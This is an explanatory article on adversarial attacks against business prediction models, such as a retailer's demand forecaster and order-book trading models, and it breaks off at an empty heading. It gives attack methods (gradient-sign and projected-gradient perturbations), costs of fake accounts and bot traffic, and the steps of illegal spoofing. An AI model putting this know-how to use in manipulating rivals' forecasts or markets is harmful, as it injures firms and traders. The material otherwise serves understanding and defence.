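# Adversarial examples against business prediction models when rivals can influence the inputs

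## Prediction models in business and the inputs a rival can change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the usual illustration, a photograph of a panda. The picture is altered so little that a viewer sees no difference, but a network that had recognised the panda now gives an incorrect answer.

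The idea came out of spam filtering. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described filtering as a game between the filter's owner and the spammer. Spammers add innocent words to their messages, the owner rebuilds the filter, and the spammers change their messages again. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that accurate image-recognition networks misclassify images after barely perceptible changes, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

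Companies use the same family of models to forecast demand, set prices, rank products and trade securities. Some of the inputs come from open markets and websites where competitors are also active. When a competitor posts a price, places an order or writes a review, that action can become part of the data behind another company's forecast. A competitor who chooses these actions carefully enough might cause a costly forecasting error.

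### How a sales forecaster works

A *predictor* is a model, trained on past data, that turns inputs into a forecast, a score, a class or a price. Suppose an online retailer wants to predict how many bags of ground coffee it will sell next week. Its predictor uses nine numbers, called *features*: the retailer's own price, whether a promotion is running, last week's sales, average sales over the last thirteen weeks, the time of year, the lowest price among rivals, the average review score, the number of new reviews, and the number of visits to the coffee's web page.

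The retailer is invented, but the features are common. The demand model in *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (2026) uses a product's own price, promotions, the season, summaries of past demand and variables that describe competing products. In *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025), a product's price relative to its cluster's average can strongly change an individual forecast. Unexpectedly, a price far below the average can lower predicted demand, perhaps because buyers of premium cars take a low price as a sign of poor quality. If such an average includes rivals' list prices, a rival can change the forecast by changing its own list prices, even when the product's price stays the same.

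Between the features and the forecast sits a neural network. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) describes a small one that estimates a store's sales for the next day, also from nine features. The features pass through a layer of 64 simple units and then a layer of 32. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers before it and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A last weighted sum gives a single number, and exponentiating that number keeps the forecast positive. A network of this size has roughly 2,750 adjustable weights. With $x$ for the features, $w$ for the weights and $f_w$ for the network, the forecast is

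$$\lambda = \exp\big(f_w(x)\big).$$

*Training* means finding good weights. The retailer takes past weeks, for which it knows the true sales $y$, and adjusts $w$ to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how badly the forecasts fit. The store model treats sales as random counts with mean $\lambda$ (a Poisson distribution) and picks the weights that make the recorded sales most likely. That amounts to minimising

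$$\lambda - y\log\lambda$$

summed over all the past observations, and for each observation the expression is smallest when the forecast equals the sales. Once training ends the retailer freezes the weights, feeds in this week's features and reads off next week's forecast. It then orders stock accordingly, and may set prices by it as well. Fortune (2017) described online retailers' pricing algorithms that weigh stock levels, sales forecasts and rivals' prices. One wholesaler, Boxed, used bots, among other methods, so as not to trail a competitor's price move by even twenty minutes.

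The training loss does not measure whether an input is genuine. If every rival price in the training data was a real offer, the weights reflect how real offers affect sales, and the network will treat the next price the same way even if it is not a real offer. Dalvi and colleagues saw the same weakness in nearly all data-mining methods at the time, which assumed that the process generating the data does not depend on what the model's owner does with it.

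### Perturbations, budgets and threat models

The honest features are $x$ and the tampered ones are $x' = x + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the *perturbation*. The *budget* is the limit on the perturbation, which is $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$ when the budget limits its size.

A small perturbation is effective because of its direction. Szegedy and colleagues reduced one small handwritten-digit network's accuracy on its training images to zero with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of those images. Attackers who know the network can find the damaging direction from its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each input.

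The size of a change is a poor measure for business data, because a cent off a price and one extra review have no common unit. A budget in money, orders or posts makes more sense. Dalvi and colleagues had already used one in their work on spam, where they gave every feature its own cost of change and assumed that the adversary acts only if the total cost is less than the gain from fooling the filter. Changes must also be plausible, since a coffee price of one cent would prompt somebody to check.

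Sales forecasts also differ from panda pictures because a change in the input may change the right answer. An altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda, but shoppers respond to a change in a rival's price. A tampered input therefore counts as an adversarial example against a forecaster only if it makes the forecast worse. Suppose the retailer would have sold 1,000 bags, and a false reading lowers the forecast to 850. If shoppers never see that reading, the retailer still has 1,000 buyers and is 150 bags short.

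An attacker can alter the inputs to a finished model when it makes a prediction, which is called *evasion*, or alter the data the firm uses to train or update the model, which is called *poisoning*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses this division for the whole field. A rival that shows a false price on Sunday evening, hours before the retailer runs its forecast, is attempting evasion. A rival could also attempt poisoning by sending fake visitors to the coffee page through months of ordinary sales, until the retrained network gives visits little weight and a real surge of interest before Christmas fails to raise the forecast. The same act can do both, because a retailer that keeps retraining its model stores this week's inputs and trains on them later.

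A *threat model* states what the attacker wants, what it can change and what it knows. A claim that a model is safe or unsafe means very little without one. In a reasonable threat model for the coffee seller, the rival might want a low forecast in December so that the retailer runs out of stock. It can change its own listed price, add twenty reviews and send 5,000 page visits. It knows that the retailer collects prices daily but knows nothing about the model's weights.

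In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights. Few rivals will ever have this knowledge, and researchers study such attacks mainly to find the worst case. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Lowd and Meek took up this problem in 2005 in *Adversarial Learning*, objecting that earlier work had unrealistically assumed perfect knowledge of the classifier. According to Vassilev and colleagues, modern black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An online service that answers in milliseconds can process that many quickly, but a retailer that forecasts coffee sales once a week would take nineteen years to produce 1,000 forecasts, and it would not publish them. A rival could watch many products at once and guess at the forecasts from prices and stock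 levels, but this is much weaker evidence than laboratory attackers usually have. It may do better to train its own model on similar data and attack that, since perturbations that mislead one model often mislead another.

### Competition, false signals and intrusion

A rival can change a retailer's forecast in different ways, one of which is ordinary competition. Suppose the rival's coffee costs $9 and the retailer's network gives that price a lot of weight. If the rival cuts the price to $8 and actually sells at $8, some shoppers leave the retailer. The forecast correctly falls because the rival has changed real market conditions.

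If the rival shows $8 only to the retailer's price-collecting software, while shoppers still see $9, the forecast falls even though sales do not. The rival has sent a false price through an open channel, without tampering with anything that belongs to the retailer.

If the rival instead steals a password and types $8 into the retailer's database, the forecast is wrong by the same amount, but the rival has broken in. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run a model to traditional cybersecurity, which uses remedies such as access controls and logs. Those remedies don't protect against a false price that the retailer's own software collects. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that adversaries in finance often work through legitimate channels of this kind, with limited budgets and pressure to look plausible.

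False signals need not be mathematically optimised, and a rival has little reason to optimise them if a crude trick works. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

Competition and false signals are sometimes hard to tell apart. A rival might cut its price for one hour at three in the morning, when software is collecting prices and almost nobody is shopping. The offer is real, but it is misleading evidence about next week. Fake reviews can mislead software too, but they can also change real demand because shoppers read them. In *RetailBench* (2026), a simulated shop for testing AI agents, reviews and news raise or lower demand within set bounds. Where reviews affect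 demand this way, a fake bad review that drives shoppers away lowers both sales and the forecast. The retailer loses money because the rival deceived its customers, even though the forecast may have been accurate. The review is an attack on the model only to the extent that the forecast falls by more than sales do. Whether a false signal is illegal depends on the market and the country.

### Which inputs a rival can write to

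A *manipulable input* is one that somebody outside the firm, such as a rival, can alter. Four of the coffee forecaster's nine inputs are manipulable: the lowest rival price, the review score, the number of new reviews and the page visits. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues threats to web applications, lists attacks on such figures as *OAT-016 Skewing*. The category covers repeated clicks, page requests or form submissions meant to alter a metric, including metrics that only the business sees.

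Fake accounts are cheap to set up. Most platforms check a new account by sending a code to a phone, and vendors sell these verifications in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, put the average price of a verification at $0.26 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan, and at $0.12 worldwide for an Amazon account. A working account costs more than these prices suggest, because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big vendor's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

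Showing software a different price from the one people see is also practical. Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues, in *Scraping airlines bots* (2021), sent one group of price-collecting bots to a copy of an airline's booking site and raised the fare by 5% on a random tenth of their requests. The bots kept coming for 53 days with no change in their pattern. The researchers report that bots disappear within minutes when a fare is far from the real one. The false fares were used to defend the airline's own site, and nobody could see what the bots' operators did with them, so the experiment shows that bots will collect false prices but not whether those prices ever misled a prediction model.

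| Channel | Who can write to it | What it costs | What stays out of a rival's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange orders | Anyone with access to the market, directly or through a broker | Fees, tied-up capital, and losses if another trader accepts an order the sender did not want filled | Other traders' orders; the exchange's matching and time stamps |
| Posted prices | Each seller, for its own listings | Lost margin if shoppers buy at the false price; very little if only bots see it | The firm's own prices; other sellers' listings |
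| Clicks and reviews | Anyone who can load a page or open an account | About $0.12 to verify an Amazon account, by the University of Cambridge figures, plus the product's price where a site accepts reviews only from buyers | Real customers' reviews; the site's record of who paid |
| News and posts | Anyone, on social networks; editors and those who persuade them, on news sites | About €10 for 200 fake comments or 90,000 fake views; far more for a story that a newsroom will carry | Other firms' official filings; government statistics |
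| Third-party data feeds | The vendor; a rival only through the sources from which the vendor collects | The cost of altering the underlying source | The vendor's cleaning and averaging; sources the rival cannot touch |

The other five features of the coffee forecaster seem harder for a rival to manipulate. A rival cannot change the time of year, and it can change the retailer's own price and promotions only by provoking the retailer to change them. The remaining two features are built from the retailer's past sales, which a rival can add to by buying coffee, though it pays the shop price for each unit of false demand.

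Reserving stock costs less than buying it. Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *When Features Gets Exploited*, describe a May 2022 attack on a single airline flight, in which someone reserved seats without paying and renewed each reservation as it expired. Bookings for six people, normally rare, rose enough to show in the airline's weekly figures, even though it had hundreds of flights. When the booking provider capped reservations at four passengers, the attackers switched to reservations for four. The researchers list weakening a competitor and forcing down a fare among the motives for such attacks, but they do not identify who carried out this one.

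Holding stock through reservations can distort a shop's forecasts even after the reservations end. The shop cannot sell the reserved stock, so its records show low sales in a week when demand was normal, and a network trained on those records will forecast too little. Ordinary shortages have the same effect, so the store model with nine features left out observations where a shortage might have hidden demand. Airlines are also exposed through searches, because the ratio of searches to bookings helps determine the price of a seat, and anyone can raise that ratio by searching for a flight without reserving anything.

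## How a small input change moves a network's prediction

A rival that can alter some of a forecaster's inputs still has to decide which way to push each one. The choice is easiest to follow in a predictor with no hidden layers, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, its score is

$$w\cdot x=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i .$$

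### Many small changes to a weighted sum

Suppose the attacker may move each input up or down by at most $\varepsilon$. A change of $\delta_i$ in one input moves the score by $w_i\delta_i$. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ to every input with a positive weight and subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every input with a negative weight. No two changes then cancel, and the score rises by

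$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| .$$

The opposite changes lower the score by the same amount. The best pattern of changes stays the same from week to week because the weights do. This pattern is a simple case of a *universal perturbation*, one that works on many inputs.

A large retailer's predictor might take 400 inputs, four for each of 100 products. In this example, the inputs vary independently and are standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the attacker can move each input by a twentieth of its standard deviation, and a move of that size shifts the score by 0.005.

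If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the score typically moves by $\sqrt{400}\times 0.005=0.1$. If the attacker matches the signs to the weights, the score moves by $400\times 0.005=2.0$. In ordinary weeks the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{400\times 0.1^2}=2.0$. The matched attack therefore moves the score by one standard deviation, although each input moves by at most a twentieth of its own standard deviation.

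Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain why image classifiers are so easy to mislead. The effect of a chosen change grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$, while the effect of a random change and the score's ordinary variation grow only in proportion to $\sqrt n$. In this example, the chosen change moves the score by $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ standard deviations, which is 1 for 400 inputs but only 0.15 for the coffee forecaster's nine.

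A rival rarely controls every input. If it controls 40 of the 400, it can move the score by 0.2, a tenth of the score's standard deviation. To move the score by 2.0, it would have to change each of its 40 inputs by half that input's standard deviation, which the retailer is more likely to notice.

| Inputs the rival controls | Largest change to each | Typical move, random signs | Largest move, chosen signs |
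|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

How far outsiders can move the retailer's prediction depends on the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs they can change. Real predictors weight their inputs unequally, so a few heavily weighted inputs can matter more than hundreds of others.

The result also depends on how one limits the size of the perturbation. A limit on each input suits a rival that worries about range checks on individual values. Another common limit applies to the overall length of the perturbation, $\sqrt{\sum\delta_i^2}$, which is 1 for 400 changes of 0.05. Under that limit, a rival that controls only 40 inputs could change each by about 0.16 and move the score by 0.63, compared with 0.2 for changes of 0.05. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) gives the general rule for linear classifiers: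 an attacker confined to $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$ needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an attacker who can use all of them, or ten times as long if $m$ is one hundredth of $d$.

Independence is the least realistic assumption here, since prices and page visits tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a common movement accounts for three quarters of the variance of every input, and half the weights are positive. The common movement then cancels out of the score, and the standard deviation of the score falls from 2.0 to 1.0, so the same attack shifts the score by two standard deviations. But the attack requires half the inputs to rise while the other half fall. That pattern is rare in honest data, and the retailer could check for it. If all the weights were positive, the common movement would swing the score by about 35 in an ordinary week, and a shift of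 2.0 would hardly matter.

### From weights to gradients

A neural network is not a weighted sum of its inputs, but over a short distance it usually behaves much like one. If $f$ is the network's output, then for a small change

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla_x f(x)\cdot\delta .$$

Here $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the gradient of the output instead of the loss. Each entry measures how the output changes with one input, as a weight does in the linear score, but the entries change as $x$ changes. Training uses an algorithm called backpropagation to calculate how the loss changes with each of the network's weights. An attacker who knows the weights can hold them fixed and use the same algorithm to calculate how the output changes with each input.

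Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into an attack that needs only one gradient calculation, the *fast gradient sign method*:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y$ the correct answer. Take three inputs for which the gradient of the loss is (−0.8, 0.1, 0.3), and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.05. The attacker lowers the first input by 0.05 and raises the other two by 0.05. The loss goes up by about $0.05\times(0.8+0.1+0.3)=0.06$. The method uses only the signs of the gradient, because with a separate limit on each input it pays to push every input to its limit.

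Goodfellow and colleagues tested altered images of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People could still read the images easily, but a linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong. A neural network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

This version of the attack is *untargeted*, since any wrong answer will do. In a *targeted* attack the attacker wants a particular wrong answer $t$, and so lowers the loss for that answer:

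$$\delta=-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big).$$

Both definitions come from classification, where the output is one of a fixed set of labels. A review filter, for example, computes a score for each review and labels the review fake if the score is above a threshold. A fake review that scores far above the threshold is still caught if an attacker lowers its score a little. In *regression*, where the output is a number such as next week's sales, there is no threshold. Almost any change to the input moves the forecast at least slightly, and the damage depends on how far it moves and in which direction.

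The standard formula needs some adjustment for the coffee forecaster. Since its forecast is $\lambda=\exp(f(x))$, the gradient of its training loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(\lambda-y)\,\nabla_x f(x).$$

If the forecast is exactly right, $\lambda-y$ is zero and the gradient of the loss gives the rival no direction. The rival also does not know next week's sales $y$. But it wants a low forecast, so it can ignore the loss and use $\delta=-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x f(x))$. Because the forecast is the exponential of $f$, a fall of 0.16 in $f$ cuts the forecast by about 15%, from 1,000 bags to 850.

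### Projected gradient descent

One step works well when the gradient stays nearly constant over the whole distance. If the gradient changes, the attacker does better to take several short steps and recalculate it after each. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this method, called *projected gradient descent*, the standard test.

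1. Start from the honest input plus a random change within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If an input has now moved further than the budget allows, return it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often between 7 and 100 times. Then start again from other random points if there is time, and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

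In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big).$$

The extra steps make the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues tested a network that they had trained on attacked inputs so that it would learn to resist them, a method called *adversarial training*. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network classified 87.3% of untouched images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty.

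The researchers also ran the attack on individual images, starting from 100,000 random points for each. The perturbations it found were far apart, but nearly all of them raised the loss by a similar amount. This suggests that a few restarts are usually enough to find a perturbation almost as damaging as any that a gradient-based attack would find, though it does not prove that nothing worse exists. It also suggests that a defender gains little by blocking one perturbation, since many others do about the same damage.

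For the coffee forecaster, the projection step would enforce the threat model's limits. It would hold five of the nine inputs at their true values, and might keep the rival's displayed price between $8.50 and $9.50, the number of new one-star reviews at a whole number up to 20, and the extra page visits at 5,000 or fewer. With so few inputs, however, the rival could try every combination instead of using gradients. There are 101 possible prices, 21 possible numbers of reviews and, in steps of 100, 51 possible levels of extra visits, which makes 108,171 combinations. A laptop could run a network of 2,750 weights on all of them in seconds. Gradients become necessary when a predictor has hundreds of manipulable inputs and there are too many combinations to try.

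Both approaches need the retailer's weights or a substitute model, unless the rival can estimate the gradient by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs.

### Why networks are vulnerable

These methods find harmful perturbations but don't explain why one nearly always exists. Researchers still have no agreed explanation, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

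Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small input changes can mislead deep networks because the networks are too close to linear. Earlier accounts had blamed extreme nonlinearity, which might leave pockets of error between the training examples. Engineers favour units that respond almost linearly because they make networks easier to train, but many small input changes then add up as they do in a weighted sum. When the researchers moved an image steadily in the direction of the gradient sign, its scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers held over a wide range instead of in small pockets. They also tested a strongly nonlinear model whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It still got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%. Models of that type do not generalise well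 to new data.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves part of this argument for a broad class of untrained image networks with random weights. In these networks, a single gradient step flips a yes-or-no output with a probability of at least 95%. The proof is similar to the linear argument. The output starts fairly close to zero, and the gradient is not small and hardly changes over the distance needed to flip the output. For most inputs that distance is of the order of $\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 400 standardised inputs this is about 1, the same length as the 400 changes of 0.05 in the linear example. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth units, and it does not cover trained networks. Because an untrained network's outputs are not accurate to begin with, the theorem does not show a loss of accuracy,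 but it does show that a tiny change can reverse a network's output even if the network has learned nothing.

Linearity cannot be the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues object that if a network were exactly linear within the budget, twenty gradient steps would do no more harm than one. Linearity also doesn't explain why training gives a network large gradients in some directions and small ones in others.

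Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the explanation in the data. They use "feature" to mean any pattern a network might compute from its inputs, not just a single input. For a case with inputs $x$, let $y$ be 1 or −1, depending on which of two answers is correct. A feature $g$ is useful if $y\,g(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to the inputs in every case.

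Suppose a network predicts whether the coffee retailer will have a busy or slow week, and one feature is the rival's standardised price. This price averages 0.3 in busy weeks and −0.3 in slow weeks, because shoppers come to the retailer when the rival is expensive. With busy weeks labelled +1 and slow weeks −1, the label times the price averages 0.3, so the feature is useful. If the rival can shift the price that the software collects by 0.5 in either direction, the worst-case average is $0.3-0.5=-0.2$, and a high collected price now indicates a slow week. Ordinary training does not penalise the use of such a feature, because it improves forecasts on data the rival hasn't manipulated.

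To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to the CIFAR-10 training images until an ordinary network placed each one in a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as "ship" on a picture of a dog. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

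A little visible information might have contributed to that result, so the researchers ran a harder version in which they assigned each class to one fixed other class. All the dogs might be labelled as ships, for example. Anything a person could recognise in the images now pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. In a separate experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the patterns that an attack-resistant network used. Ordinary training on those images produced a network that was also considerably resistant to attack.

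This explains why networks trained separately on similar data often fail on the same perturbations. It also implies that a predictor that ignores its fragile features loses some real information. But it does not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that mislead a network but contain nothing from which a new network can learn the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether the fragile features should be called useful at all, because researchers had extracted them from only one kind of model, networks trained on labelled images.

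More recent work looks at how a network stores what it has learned. A layer can represent more features than it has units if it gives each feature a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units, and lets the directions overlap. Researchers call this *superposition*. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, with each direction of length 1, then the network's reading of feature $j$ is

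$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The network's reading of feature $j$ includes interference from other features, which is the sum of each feature's strength times its overlap with $j$. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can increase it by activating many features slightly. For example, fifty features, each with a strength of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.1 with feature $j$, add $50\times0.2\times0.1=1$ to the reading, as much as if feature $j$ were fully present.

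In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether superposition, which is storing more features than a network has units, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small artificial networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks that stored more features were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image network, images altered by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. But nobody has a way to raise or lower superposition directly in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could not measure how much of that network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

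Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. They trained small networks to identify the largest of several totals, using fewer units than totals. They calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between the stored directions, then searched for one using projected gradient descent. The calculated perturbations and those from the search had a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is identical and random directions score about 0. When they gave the network one unit for each total, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

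The match was weaker in image networks. When one such network had to represent ten classes with only two units, the overlaps predicted the pattern of the attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary. The linear score with 400 inputs stores no overlapping features but is still vulnerable if the true answer does not change with the score.

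Salvatore and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the geometry of the region of possible images that a network assigns to each class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident, then measured in how many directions the samples spread out. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 directions. Real photographs of one class spread over roughly 10 to 20 of them, but an ordinary network's region for that class spread over about 3,060. A region that fills so much of the space passes close to almost every image, so a small change can turn a photograph of a dog into an image the network confidently labels a cat.

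Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those regions. Even the most resistant network's regions had about 250 dimensions. This fits the theory, but it is a correlation, and having fewer dimensions might be a result of resistance rather than its cause. The theory is also more informative about how near the closest error is than about which inputs an attacker should change to reach it.

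These explanations overlap, and more than one may be true of the same network. The main experiments all used images or artificial data. The explanation based on fragile features seems to apply best to business predictors, because a rival's displayed price or a count of new reviews can be a good predictor and still be easy to falsify. The arguments that depend on a large number of inputs apply less to a forecaster with only nine. Superposition probably matters less for that forecaster too, since a first layer of 64 units has more than enough units to represent nine inputs separately. Both matter more for a trading model that compresses thousands of price series or news articles.

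### What accuracy and noise tests miss

A firm normally checks a predictor on past data held back from training, which measures its average performance on inputs that arise naturally. In the linear example, without an attacker, all 400 inputs would practically never lean the way an attacker would push them in the same week, so the test data contain no such week. The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* points out that attackers can find harmful inputs even for a model that is right on 100% of its test data. Mądry and colleagues trained a network that read 99.2% of unaltered handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% of the same digits after a one-step attack.

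It helps to report two figures for a model. *Clean accuracy* is its accuracy on inputs nobody has tampered with, and *robust accuracy* is its accuracy when an attacker can change each input up to a stated limit. In the study by Salvatore and colleagues, one ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% when attacks could change each colour value by up to about 3% of the brightness range. A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may succeed where the tested ones failed.

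Adding random noise to a model's inputs is a weak substitute for an attack. In the linear example, random signs move the score by 0.5 or more in a given direction only about once in three million tries. A firm could run a million noisy copies of an input and conclude that the score never moves by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, even though a chosen input change of the same size as the noise moves it by a full standard deviation. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs withstood random noise at least 15 times as large as the chosen change that defeated it. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the chance of a random change causing an error shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows.

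Training on noisy inputs does not help much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size as their attack. Depending on the type of noise, these networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise. A larger network trained on attacked digits misclassified 17.9% of them.

Random tests are more informative when a rival controls only a few inputs. The chance that random signs exactly match the attacker's choice is one in $2^{400}$ with 400 inputs, but one in 16 with four. With four inputs, a few hundred random trials at the full budget would therefore almost certainly include the worst combination of signs.

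## Exchange orders and price feeds that mislead trading models

A trading model may take thousands of inputs from a stock exchange, too many for random trials to cover, and any trader can change many of them.

### The order book as an input

A *limit order* is an offer to buy shares at or below a stated price, or to sell them at or above one. Unmatched orders wait in the *order book*, a list of how many shares traders want to buy or sell at each price. The highest price a buyer offers is the best bid, and the lowest price a seller will accept is the best ask. When a new order meets the other side's price, the exchange carries out the trade, normally starting with the order that has waited longest at that price. Traders can also cancel waiting orders.

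The exchange sends out every new order, cancellation and trade as a message, and very few of these messages are trades. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (Bismuth, Mohl and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4.4 million messages a day for Google's shares between 2022 and 2025, of which 1.45% were trades. An order that never fills is therefore ordinary, which makes misleading orders hard to pick out.

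Many trading models forecast prices from the order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders, because a surplus of buy orders often comes before a price rise. A rival can change such a model's inputs by placing an order. The exchange sends the same numbers to everyone, so the rival knows how the change will look to the model, whereas someone who sticks a patch on a road sign to mislead a car's camera has to guess.

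One common summary of the book is the *size-weighted average*, in which each price $p_i$ counts in proportion to the number of shares $s_i$ waiting there:

$$\text{SWA}=\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Suppose buyers are bidding for 1,000 shares at each of $8.97, $8.98 and $8.99, and sellers are offering 1,000 at each of $9.00, $9.01 and $9.02. The average price, weighted by shares, is $8.995. If a rival offers to sell another 500 shares at $9.02, the average rises to about $8.997. If it instead bids for another 500 at $8.97, the average falls to about $8.993. Neither order changes the best bid or ask, and nobody trades. Extra sell orders raise this average because they sit at the higher prices.

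### How spoofing works

Traders were placing misleading orders long before anyone attacked a neural network with them. In *spoofing*, a trader places orders that it intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made this illegal in the United States. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, sets out the steps for a trader who owns shares and wants a better price for them:

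1. Place large buy orders slightly below the best bid.
2. Wait for other traders to see the apparent demand and raise their own bids.
3. Move the fake orders up with the price, but keep them from filling.
4. Sell the shares at the higher price and cancel the fake orders.

*Layering* is a version in which the trader spreads the fake orders over several prices. In both versions, the trader profits when people and programs trade on the false signal (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020).

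Byrd simulated a market to see who loses from spoofing. Of its 1,010 ordinary traders, 1,000 ignored the order book and acted on private estimates of the share's value, while ten used the book to predict short-term price moves. Over 1,160 simulated days with various settings, spoofing hurt the ten that used the book. The others gained a little, presumably because the ten could no longer exploit them. Wang and Wellman had earlier modelled the same division in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, where the spoofer targets the traders who predict from the book.

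Fake orders move a learned forecast more when they are larger or closer to the best price. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a network with 64 hidden units on a million orders from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to predict how the price would move over the next second. They then added imaginary orders to its inputs. The forecast moved most when these orders were worth $50,000 or more and were within a few hundredths of a percent of the best price. Large Bitcoin orders also moved the forecast for Ether, another cryptocurrency, so a rival may be able to influence a forecast without placing orders in the market being forecast. The exact figures are uncertain because Fabre and Challet averaged over only ten moments for each combination of size and distance.

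A spoofer therefore faces a trade-off. A fake order near the best price has the most influence, but it might fill and leave the spoofer with a large unwanted position. An order further away is safer but has less effect. Fabre and Challet used their network to weigh influence against risk for 8.6 million large Bitcoin orders from four days in December 2024. For 31% of them, a spoofer could have expected to gain by placing that order. This figure doesn't measure how much spoofing took place, because the data don't identify traders and honest dealers also post orders at several prices at once. It also includes orders with any expected gain, however small, on a genuine sale of just $100.

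### Two obstacles: an unknown model and an unknown future

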